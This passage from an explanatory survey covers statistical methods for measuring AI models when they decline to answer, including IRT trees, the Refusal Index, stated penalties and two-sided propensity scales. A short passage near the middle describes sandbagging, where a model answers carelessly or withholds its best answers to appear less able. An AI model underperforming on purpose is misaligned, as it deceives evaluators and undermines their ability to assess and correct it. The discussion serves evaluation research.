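*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on non-answers, distinguishes three main reasons for declining. The question may be unanswerable, for instance because it is ambiguous or lacks necessary context. The AI model may be too unsure of its answer. The question or the answer may also conflict with human values, such as safety or privacy. The survey calls declining for any of these reasons abstention, a broader use of the word than the one here.

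In the formal version, an AI system has a score from 0 to 1 for each of the three considerations. It declines completely if any score is 0 and answers normally if all three are 1. In other cases, the system's designer decides how to combine the scores. Any of the considerations could therefore cause a non-answer, but the benchmark record shows only the result.

The reasons have very different implications for ability:

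- If a question has no correct answer, ability on it is undefined, and the researcher should leave it out.
- If the AI model is unsure, it would probably have been wrong more often than on the items it answered.
- If it objects to the request, the non-answer may say almost nothing about whether it could have answered.

Suppose that each reason accounts for 10 of the 30 non-answers in the example, and that the AI model would have correctly answered 2 of the 10 items it was unsure about and 7 of the 10 it objected to. Its ability on the 90 answerable items is then 59/90, or 66%. At the same success rates, its ability would be 56% if it had been unsure about all 30 items and 71% if it had objected to all 30.

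An IRT tree with a single ω treats all these cases alike. As Pohl and Becker point out, the two-trait model assumes that one trait explains the whole pattern of non-answers. But an AI model that declines one question about toxins will probably decline others, and this is a poor predictor of whether it will answer "I don't know" when asked for an obscure date. Non-answers then violate local independence at the first fork, for the same reason that uneven willingness violates it in an ordinary 2PL.

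Using one trait can also hide a relationship with ability. Suppose that confidence and readiness to comply with risky requests are independent and contribute equally to ω. Suppose also that confidence correlates with ability at 0.4 and readiness to comply at −0.4, perhaps because developers train the strongest AI models to be stricter. An "I don't know" then suggests lower ability and a refusal suggests higher ability, but the two effects cancel out in ω. The estimated correlation between ω and θ is zero, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that non-answers carry no information about ability.

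The obvious remedy is to add another fork, so that the first separates refusals from other responses, the second separates "I don't know" from answers, and the third separates right answers from wrong ones. De Boeck and Partchev's framework allows this, with a separate trait at each fork. Unanswerable items would still need separate treatment, because declining is the correct response to them.

A longer tree also leaves more data missing. If an AI model refuses a question, we can't observe whether it would have been confident enough to answer. The order of the forks matters too, because an AI model may have two reasons for declining and give only one. Suppose it would refuse a question about toxins because of the topic, and it also lacks the knowledge to answer. If its response mentions only the topic, the tree records a refusal and treats its confidence as unknown.

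### When the grader confuses the outcomes

All of these methods depend on the grader recognizing non-answers, which can be hard. Wen and colleagues describe partial non-answers, in which an AI model says it can't answer but then guesses. Other models answer cautiously with a disclaimer or present several perspectives without choosing one. Researchers identify non-answers with keyword matching, another language model or human graders, and these approaches may classify such responses differently.

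The table shows how the results of the example change if the grader mislabels just 10 of the 100 responses.

| Grader's error | Correct, wrong, non-answers | Accuracy on attempted items | Range for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 20, 30 | 71% | 50–80% |
| Marks 10 non-answers as wrong | 50, 30, 20 | 63% | 50–70% |
| Marks 10 wrong answers as non-answers | 50, 10, 40 | 83% | 50–90% |
| Marks 10 right answers as non-answers | 40, 20, 40 | 67% | 40–80% |

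The first error is the most serious because it makes the range too narrow. If the AI model's true ability is 75%, the grader's mistake leaves that value outside the range. The other two errors make the range wider than necessary, but it still contains the true value.

Such mistakes can also create a false correlation between willingness to answer and ability in an IRT tree. Suppose all the AI models in a sample would get 71% of the items right, but some decline more often than others. If the grader marks a third of the non-answers as wrong, the AI models that decline most will appear to be the least able.

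Balanced responses were another ambiguous case in the political study. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral category, so the grader, Mistral-Small, had to classify these responses as agreement, disagreement or non-answers. Its classifications may have affected both the non-answer rates and the positions on the left–right scale. The researchers warn that language-model judges often lack validation.

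A researcher can estimate a grader's error rates by having people label a sample of the responses. If the grader marks a third of non-answers as wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, the 20 non-answers recorded in the table's second row imply a true count of 30. The sample should include responses from every AI model, because a grader may recognize how one developer's models decline but misread how another's do.

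## Asking again under different instructions or penalties

Every method that works from a single run requires an assumption about the unanswered items. With a language model, the researcher can ask those items again. In the earlier example, an AI model got 50 of 100 items right, got 20 wrong and declined 30, so its ability could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Suppose the researcher reruns it with an instruction to answer everything, and it gets 6 of the 30 declined items right. Its estimated ability is then 56%.

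The researcher assumes that the instruction changes willingness but not ability, so the instruction serves as an exclusion restriction. The estimate of 56% also requires the instruction to raise willingness to 1. Otherwise, some of the 24 remaining failures could come from not trying.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that instructions can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is normally slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstains. When the prompt states how the answers will be scored, GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini.

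The same paper has enough data to estimate how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would do on the questions it normally declines. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, it got 37% of SimpleQA right. Its average score was 0.07, counting one point for each right answer and minus one for each error, so it must have got about 30% wrong and declined about 33%. When instructed never to abstain, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed equally accurate, the 9 extra percentage points came from the questions it had declined, so it got about 27% of those right, compared with 55% of the questions it had chosen to answer. Three other leading models had declined at most about 7% of the questions, and the instruction raised their accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

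### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues used this kind of rerun to define the Refusal Index, which measures how well a model chooses the questions it declines. Despite its name, the index concerns abstention, and they warn that it may not apply to refusals made for safety reasons.

In the first pass, the model may either answer a question or return "UNANSWERED". In the second, the researchers give it only the questions it declined, with an instruction to always give an answer. Suppose it declines 50 of 100 questions, gets 10 of the other 50 wrong, and then gets 40 of the declined questions wrong in the second pass. The two passes together give this table:

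| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Declined in the first pass | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If declining had nothing to do with being wrong, the model would have both declined and failed about 25 questions. To express the difference between 25 and 40 as a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two latent values. One, Z_R, is higher for questions the model is more inclined to decline, and the other, Z_W, is higher for questions it is more likely to get wrong. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. The model declines when Z_R exceeds a threshold τ_R, and its answer is wrong when Z_W exceeds a threshold τ_W. The thresholds follow from the totals:

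τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where r is the proportion declined, μ is the proportion wrong once every question has an answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. Here r and μ are both 0.5, so both thresholds are 0. Software then searches for the ρ that makes the table most probable. When both thresholds are 0, there is an exact formula:

P(declined and wrong) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

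Setting this to 0.40 gives ρ = sin(0.3π), or about 0.81. The last step converts ρ into a rank correlation, which depends only on how the questions are ordered:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) ≈ 0.80

An index of 1 would mean that the model is always more inclined to decline questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 would mean no relationship. A single run can't reveal this relationship, as Molenberghs and colleagues' theorem implies, but the second pass can if the exclusion restriction holds.

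The assumption of normal distributions is hard to check because, once the totals are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, and some value of ρ always reproduces it exactly. Pan and colleagues report that the assumption fitted best on average when compared with three other forms of dependence, but for this reason the result is weak evidence that the latent values are normal. A better test is whether the index stays the same when the model declines more or fewer questions, since a wrong distribution would usually make it change.

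### How stable the index is

Pan and colleagues calculated the index for 16 models on five datasets. They tested its stability in the five-model experiment described earlier, which used SimpleQA. The four versions of the first prompt differed in how strongly they urged caution and in how many of the ten worked examples showed the reply "UNANSWERED". For each measure, the table shows the change from a model's least cautious run to its most cautious one, divided by the model's average across the four runs. The last column shows the standard deviation across the four runs, also divided by that average.

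| Measure | Average change | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | +0.49 | 0.19 |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two) | −0.54 | 0.22 |
| Refusal Index | +0.07 | 0.09 |

The average change of +0.07 makes the index look steadier than it is, because increases in some models cancel out decreases in others. The five changes range from −0.19 to +0.42 and average 0.18 when their signs are ignored, which is still only a third of the average change in the F-score. The largest change is for Gemma-3-12B, whose index is also the least trustworthy, since the paper reports it as 0.25, which is outside its confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

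All 16 models have a positive index on SimpleQA, which supports the earlier conclusion that language models tend to decline factual questions they are worse at. The relationship is moderate at best, with the index ranging from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4 was much less willing to answer than GPT-4.1, which has an index of 0.28, but was better at choosing what to decline. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and answered 9% correctly, while GPT-4.1 declined 6% and answered 34% correctly.

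The index is less consistent when it ranks models across datasets. Pan and colleagues compared rankings over eight settings, using a statistic that equals 1 when all the rankings agree. It was 0.47 for the index, 0.87 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-score. The index was more consistent than the other two only after they statistically removed the effects of accuracy and of the non-answer rate. That adjustment is reasonable for a measure meant to be independent of both, but a model's index on one dataset is still a fairly poor guide to its rank on another.

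### Whether the answers themselves change

The second pass covers only the declined questions, so it can't show whether the new instruction would also have changed the answers to the others. Pan and colleagues address this in an appendix by comparing pairs of prompts on the questions the model answered under both. The two answers received the same grade more than 90% of the time, including when one prompt was the instruction to always answer.

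This is some evidence that the prompts don't change ability, but it is weaker than it looks. Gemma-3-12B is right on only about 6% of the SimpleQA questions it attempts, so even if the grades in two runs were statistically independent, they would agree 89% of the time, mostly because both answers would be wrong. Agreement of 90% also allows accuracy to shift by up to 10 percentage points if every changed grade moves in the same direction. And the comparison leaves out questions that the model declined under one of the prompts, which are the ones that matter most.

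A researcher could test the assumption more directly by repeating every question in the second pass. In the example, the model answered 50 questions in the first pass and got 40 right. If it gets 45 of those 50 right under the new instruction, the instruction has probably done more than make it answer. Repeating the first prompt unchanged would show how much of the difference is random variation between runs.

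Pan and colleagues also mark any non-answer in the second pass as wrong, which treats continued withholding as ignorance. Suppose the model in the example could correctly answer 20 of the 50 declined questions, but declines 10 of those 20 again. The table would still give an ability of 50% and an index of 0.80, although the true ability is 60% and the true index is about 0.59. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely decline under the second prompt, so the error is probably small for factual questions. It could be large for dangerous ones, since a model that refuses because of the danger may ignore an instruction to always answer.

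### Penalties that set a threshold

A researcher can also vary willingness gradually, by telling the model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k)

A model that maximizes its score will therefore answer every question when k = 0, but only those it is at least 50% confident about when k = 1, 75% when k = 3, and 90% when k = 9.

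In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating such a rule in the prompts of mainstream benchmarks. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3, and their 2026 paper uses 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile above 67% confidence. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if it follows the rule at every threshold, and suggest auditing this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

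Varying the penalty lets researchers apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure separately how well a person can distinguish a faint signal from noise and how readily the person reports one. In a benchmark, these correspond to how well the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones and how much confidence it requires before it answers.

Suppose model G has 100 items and always knows its chance of success. That chance is 95% on 40 items, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 10% on the last 20. If it follows the stated penalties, its expected results are:

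| Penalty k | Required confidence | Answered | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 |

Plotting the number of right answers against the number of items answered gives a curve for each model. At the end of model G's curve, where it has answered every item, 68% of its answers are right, which is its ability. Model H has the same ability but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it is 68% confident about every item. If each model answers 60 items, model H gets about 41 right and model G gets 54. The curves end at the same point, but model G's is higher before that because model G ranks its answers better.

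Suppose model J has the same chances as model G but answers only 40 items when the penalty is 1. It lies on the same curve as model G, at the point that would be right for a penalty of 9. It matches model G in ability and in how well it ranks its own answers, and differs only in being less willing to answer. A single run at a penalty of 1 would show that model J answers fewer items and gets a larger share of them right, but not how it would do on the items it skipped.

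The Refusal Index summarizes the shape of such a curve in one number. Pan and colleagues consider two AI models that have the same accuracy when they answer every question. They prove that, under their normal model, the two curves have the same end points, and the AI model with the higher index gets more answers right at every non-answer rate in between.

### Whether models follow the stated penalty

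This way of tracing the curve works only if the model responds to the penalty. If it answers the same items at every k, the runs give only one point on the curve. Researchers have found responses ranging from none to clear but insufficient.

The largest models respond most clearly. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, using partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at the two highest thresholds they all scored lower than a model that always abstains would have. They may have applied too low a threshold or overestimated their chances of being right, and the scores alone don't show which.

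Other tests found that stated penalties had little or no effect on whether models answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated penalties for wrong answers on three benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to questions for experts. Models still answered almost everything, even when the penalty made widespread abstention the best policy. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading language models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states penalties.

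Models can have a consistent confidence threshold of their own even if they follow a stated one poorly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured Gemma 27B's confidence in one phase of an experiment and used it to predict abstention in another. With no threshold in the prompt, the model was estimated to switch from answering to abstaining when its confidence fell below 38.6%. Under the scoring rule above, that corresponds to a penalty of about 0.6 points. When the prompt stated a threshold, Gemma abstained more as the threshold rose.

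Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording around it. The main test used twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages in four model families. The table shows their average abstention rate on 500 factual questions, with and without a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain".

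| Stated threshold | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on abstention, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced it in both formats. These models abstained just as often under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, so a researcher who saw only the 92% in the last row could wrongly conclude that they were carefully obeying the strict threshold.

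Without the line, some decisions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed confidence in its answers should never decline an item at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Moon found such inconsistencies on 13.5% of the items on average and 40% in the worst case. The results with the line are easier to reconcile with a rule, since a model that was less than 50% confident about nearly everything would abstain at all three thresholds. But that confidence would be far too low. When Moon used the models' own judgments of their answers, corrected with the answer key, 46% of the items passed a 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right.

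Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own chances of being correct. The prompt gave a model one of its answers and the probability that it was correct, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain under a threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. A gradual response to the threshold also scores well below 1, but 0.04 is close to no response. The average rose to 0.18 when the same choice came without a question. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two slightly larger models, did better on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

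These are small models, and Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones respond better. But Moon's findings show why researchers need to check the response at several thresholds before interpreting it.

### Applying the threshold from outside

A researcher can avoid relying on the model's response to penalties by requiring an answer to every item, then asking the model in a separate chat whether each answer is correct. The probability the model gives to "yes" serves as its confidence, and the researcher traces the whole curve by varying the confidence threshold. Comparing the curve with the model's own decisions to answer or decline shows how willing it is to answer.

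Moon tested this approach with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, which selected 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers. Raising the threshold can't increase the number selected, because the researcher applies it. However, a model's stated probability usually needs correcting against questions with known answers, and the correction may not carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the answers selected at 75% scored worse than always abstaining.

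Developers could instead train models to follow stated thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims the first successful training of a single model to do this. Moon's attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model was less successful. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but more than 90% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. Even successful training would mainly help researchers study the newly trained model, since training might change which questions a model declines and how well it answers them.

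### When the exclusion restriction fails

A heavy penalty, like the instruction to work carefully in the earlier example, may lead a model to reason for longer and so answer better, while a demand for a short reply may cut its reasoning off. Fixing the length of the reasoning would help, though the model could still reason differently within that length.

Models sometimes change their answers between prompts, and this can alter a conclusion even when the questions are short. Moon compared the answers that models withheld with those they would have withheld if they had followed their own judgments of which answers were correct. For every 100 non-answers, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers than they would have under that rule. Two ways of adjusting for answers that changed between prompts gave estimates of about 1 and about 15.

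Forced answers can also be lucky guesses. Suppose an AI model declines 30 of 100 multiple-choice items, each with four options, and knows nothing about those 30. If the second instruction makes it guess, it will get 7.5 of them right on average, and an ability of 50% will appear to be 57.5%. The researcher can correct for this by subtracting a third of a point for each of the 22.5 wrong guesses, but only if the guesses are random. Someone who can rule out two options will do better than chance, and so may a language model. Open-ended questions such as those in SimpleQA largely avoid the problem because a random guess is almost never right.

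Asking again fails most seriously when the model keeps withholding. It may answer carelessly under the second instruction, or give a wrong answer instead of a non-answer. The Refusal Index is especially vulnerable to sandbagging because its second pass excludes questions that the model got wrong in the first. Penalties don't solve this, since a sandbagging model could also withhold its best answers and so appear to rank them badly.

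Correct answers in the second pass show that the model had more ability than its first score suggested, once the researcher has allowed for guessing and changes in reasoning. The second pass gives only a lower bound on ability, because the model may be able to answer questions that it fails again. If the model responds to neither instructions nor incentives, the researcher needs a stronger intervention, such as retraining it to give its best performance.

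## Scales on which too much and too little both cause failure

On a benchmark where every question has an answer and errors aren't penalized, answering more readily can only raise an AI model's score. Other benchmarks include unanswerable questions and give a point for declining them. Suppose such a benchmark has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and a developer tests three versions of an AI model that differ only in caution.

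| Version | Answerable questions it gets right | Unanswerable questions it declines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Moderate | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Very cautious | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Caution can't be the θ of a 2PL here, because the 2PL's curve only rises. A 2PL fitted to these results would order the versions by score (reckless, very cautious, moderate) rather than by caution. Reversing the scale would still leave the moderate version at one end. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many propensities cause failure at both extremes, and they developed a form of IRT for them.

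### The two-sided curve

In this approach, every item has an ideal band from a lower bound l to an upper bound u. An AI model will probably succeed if its tendency θ lies inside the band. In one example, the model must choose the best of three offers: $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second offer is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. If θ stands for risk aversion, a model with a very low θ will choose the 1% chance of $500, and one with a high θ will take the certain $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the band for this item between −3 and 1.

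The chance of success is the product of a rising logistic curve and a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ))

Here s sets the steepness of both curves and A raises the peak to 1. If a is the item's basic slope and r is half the width of its band, then

s = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(sr)²

For the band from −3 to 1 with a = 1, r is 2, so s is 1.65 and A is 1.08.

| θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Chance of success |
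|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Both factors here depend on the same θ, whereas the factors in the similar-looking product w × p come from different traits.

The adjustments to s and A correct a flaw in the plain product. With s = 1 and A = 1, an AI model in the middle of this band would succeed only 78% of the time, and one in the middle of a band from 0 to 1 only 39% of the time. A narrow band should make an item less tolerant of bias, but it shouldn't stop a well-balanced AI model from getting the item right. Suppose an AI model has to pick the pot with more money. A slight preference for red is enough to make it choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but only a much stronger preference would make it choose the red pot over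 a blue one with $200. An AI model with no preference gets both items right. With the adjustments, the chance of success is always 1 at the midpoint and, when a = 1, between 0.50 and 0.57 at the bounds. The formula still fails for a band of zero width, such as [0, 0], because computing s then requires dividing by zero.

If an item has no upper bound, the falling curve equals 1 everywhere. As u grows, s approaches a and A approaches 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the ordinary 2PL with difficulty l. The 2PL is therefore the special case in which an AI model can't have too much of the trait. Removing the lower bound instead leaves a curve that only falls.

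The idea comes from ideal-point models, which psychologists use to study attitudes. Someone may disagree with the statement "taxes should be slightly lower" because they want much lower taxes or because they want higher ones, so agreement peaks among people whose position matches the statement. Luo and colleagues mapped language models and benchmark items so that a model's success also depends on how close it is to an item, but they estimated the items' positions from the scores, whereas Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set each item's band in advance.

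### Easy items and fixed bands

The two-sided curve has no term for ability, so an AI model that fails for lack of skill can appear to have too much or too little of the tendency. Suppose a perfectly balanced AI model, with θ = −1, takes many items that all have the band from −3 to 1, and lacks the skill for 30% of them. The curve equals 0.70 at θ = −2.62 and at θ = 0.62, so the software will report one of these values, although the true value is halfway between them.

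Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deal with this by making the items so easy that ability should hardly matter. They wrote sets of multiple-choice items for four tendencies: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each set has about 250 items according to the paper's main text, but between 348 and 359 according to an appendix. One item offers a choice between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, and a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the first option is clearly best. The item's band runs from −1 to 3, since only a strongly risk-seeking AI model would gamble.

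GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, set the bands. For each tendency, the researchers gave it a rubric describing seven levels, from −3 to 3, with examples. For each item, GPT-4.1 first identified the option that an unbiased decision-maker would choose. It then worked outwards from 0 in both directions, judging at each level whether a decision-maker with that much bias would still choose that option more than half the time. The last level in each direction at which the answer was yes became the bound on that side.

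Fixing the bands in advance gives the scale a zero point and a direction, which the scores alone can't provide. It also lets a researcher estimate θ for a single AI model without testing any others, and avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticize in most uses of IRT.

Errors in the annotated bounds carry over into the estimates of θ. If GPT-4.1 places every bound one level too high, every estimated θ will also be one level too high, and the curves will fit the responses just as well. The annotation rule may also cause a smaller error. An upper bound of 1 means that a decision-maker at level 1 chooses correctly more than half the time and one at level 2 does not. The 50% point therefore lies between 1 and 2, but the curve puts it at about 1. An AI model that behaves exactly as the rubric describes for level 2 will pass items with an upper bound of 2 and fail those with an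 upper bound of 1, so its estimated θ will be about 1.5.

### Steering twelve AI models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether the estimates respond to a known change by giving twelve AI models seven system prompts for each tendency. The prompts ranged from an absolute preference for one extreme (−3) through neutrality (0) to an absolute preference for the other (+3). Each model also took the items without a system prompt. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

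The estimated θ mostly followed the prompt's level, correlating with it at more than 0.9 in about three quarters of the 48 combinations of AI model and tendency. The table shows one close match and two failures. Nemo is Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, with 14 billion parameters, and this version of Llama 3.2 has 3 billion.

| | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo, risk aversion | −2.17 | −1.46 | −0.67 | −0.10 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 2.75 |
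| Nemo, introversion (−) to extraversion (+) | 2.74 | −0.78 | −0.38 | 0.09 | −0.29 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| Llama 3.2, ultracrepidarianism | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.18 |

Nemo's estimates correlate with the prompted levels at 0.99 for risk aversion but only 0.12 for introversion, mostly because the prompt for extreme introversion produced an estimate of strong extraversion. Without that prompt, the introversion correlation would be 0.90. The same prompt also produced estimates on the wrong side of zero for three other AI models. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma 3, had the same estimate, 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, and a fit no better than assuming an equal chance of success on every item. The software probably returned a default value in both cases.

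Nemo's result is harder to dismiss, since its standard error is only 0.14. Nemo may have misunderstood the prompt, but a two-sided curve can also make the two extremes hard to tell apart. An AI model that fails an item with a band from −1 to 1 is equally likely to have θ = 3 or θ = −3. Only items with off-center bands can distinguish the two, and an optimizer that starts on the wrong side may stay there.

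The fit failed for o1 when it was prompted to be extremely reluctant to speak beyond its knowledge. The estimate of θ was −13.68, with a standard error of 393, on a scale meant to run from −3 to 3. This can happen when no finite θ fits best. For example, if an AI model fails every item, its results become more probable the further θ lies from all the bands.

Llama 3.2 had the opposite problem. Even the prompt for extreme ultracrepidarianism left its estimate slightly below zero. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that it either lacked the capability to follow the prompts or resisted them. The estimate of θ therefore still doesn't separate inability from unwillingness.

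These experiments partly support the researchers' claim to measure propensities, because they show that the method can usually detect changes in an AI model's choices and place them roughly in order. But the prompts gave the AI models rules that closely resemble the rubrics. Under the prompt for strong risk aversion, for example, the AI model must choose the safer option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much on average or the safe one guarantees a significant loss. An AI model that applies this rule literally will produce a high estimate of risk aversion, so the results depend on the AI models' ability to follow instructions as well as on the quality of the scale.

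The estimates without a system prompt are closer to what a safety researcher wants to know, but there is no known level to compare them with. They can also differ sharply from the estimates under a neutral prompt. Llama 3.2's estimated risk aversion was −2.79 by default, which is extreme risk-seeking, and 1.33 when the prompt asked for no preference. Both figures may be accurate for their own conditions, but then neither describes a fixed trait of the model.

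Many of the items also describe an imaginary situation and list things the AI model "could" do, even though Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize earlier tests for asking what an AI model would do outside realistic or consequential situations. An AI model that picks the prudent option on a hypothetical item might still invent an answer to a real question.

### Predicting success on other benchmarks

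The researchers also tested whether information about propensities helps predict which questions an AI model will get right. They compiled 360 questions with accompanying passages. Half of the passages contained the answer, and for the rest the correct response was to say that the question was unanswerable. Nine AI models answered the questions under a cautious, a neutral and an ultracrepidarian prompt (one that encourages answering beyond one's knowledge).

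For each AI model and prompt, the researchers trained three versions of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The first used only ratings of each item on 18 sources of difficulty, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it requires. The second also used the item's band for ultracrepidarianism, and the third used its bands for all four tendencies.

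The random forest's predictions were scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the random forest gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the AI model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Prompt | Ability ratings only | With the ultracrepidarianism band | With all four bands |
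|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Ultracrepidarian | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The bands improved average AUROC by about 0.02 under every prompt, although predictions got worse for some AI models. This gain is small, given that the researchers chose the benchmark because ultracrepidarianism should matter there. The width of the bands matters, since replacing each band with its midpoint lowered AUROC by 0.009 to 0.017, roughly half of the gain or more. The midpoint doesn't distinguish an item that only a perfectly neutral AI model can pass from one on which the tendency makes no difference.

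On six ordinary benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and LSAT admissions tests, the bands added only 0.0015 to AUROC (p = 0.38) when the random forest had trained on other items from the same benchmarks. Chance could easily explain a gain that small. The bands added 0.019 (p = 0.0068) when the random forest had to predict results on a benchmark absent from its training. Possibly it can learn the quirks of familiar benchmarks from the ability ratings, but needs more general information for a new one. The second result is encouraging, but its p-value comes from comparing twelve AI models on the same six benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about whether the gain would appear on others.

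Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behavior on held-out tasks. These random forests do not test that claim, because they use the items' annotations and never the estimated θ. Their success shows that annotating an item's demands on a tendency helps predict where a given AI model will fail. On the set with unanswerable questions, the annotations may help partly by indicating which questions lack an answer, information that a random forest could use without any measure of the AI model's caution.

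The combined test also doesn't separate ability from propensity within one latent-variable model. Such a model could multiply a 2PL curve for ability by a two-sided curve for propensity, and estimate both traits from the same responses. On hard items, it would again face the identification problem of w × p. Rubrics for both kinds of demand would help, because lack of ability and excessive caution should then reduce success along different dimensions of the items. But this would work only if the two kinds of demand varied separately across items and the annotator rated both accurately. The random forest estimates neither trait, so its AUROC can't show how much of an AI model's failure comes from each.

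### A battery of 28 tendencies

In October 2026, an overlapping team published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which extends the method to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, impatience, the "Big Five" personality traits, narcissism, and values such as tradition and security. The release contains a rubric for each tendency and 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then annotated them without seeing those bands.

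The two sets of bands agreed exactly on 30.5% of the items, and both bounds were within one level of each other on 83.2%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the intended bands came in only six forms, in equal numbers: [−3, 0], [−3, 1], [−3, 2], [−2, 3], [−1, 3] and [0, 3]. An annotator who ignored the items and always gave the band [−2, 2] would be within one level on four of the six, or 67% of the items. GPT-5.1 did worse than this on two tendencies, universalism (54%) and benevolence (64%).

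Agreement was lowest for bands that end at 0. Fewer than 9% of them matched exactly, because GPT-5.1 tended to extend them past 0. Items with these bands should distinguish a neutral AI model from a mildly biased one, so errors in them matter most for a model without a strong tendency. The paper notes that the bands have no ground truth and that the comparison tests only their internal consistency. Two language models from the same developer could also agree because they make the same mistake about what a biased decision-maker would do.

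All six band types reach one end of the scale, so no item in the battery is designed to detect both too much and too little of a tendency. If the rubrics' lowest and highest levels include everything beyond them, as their descriptions imply, each item needs only a rising or a falling curve. A researcher can still identify an AI model with a moderate tendency by combining rising and falling items. For example, if a model passes the items with the bands [−3, 0] and [0, 3], its θ should be close to 0.

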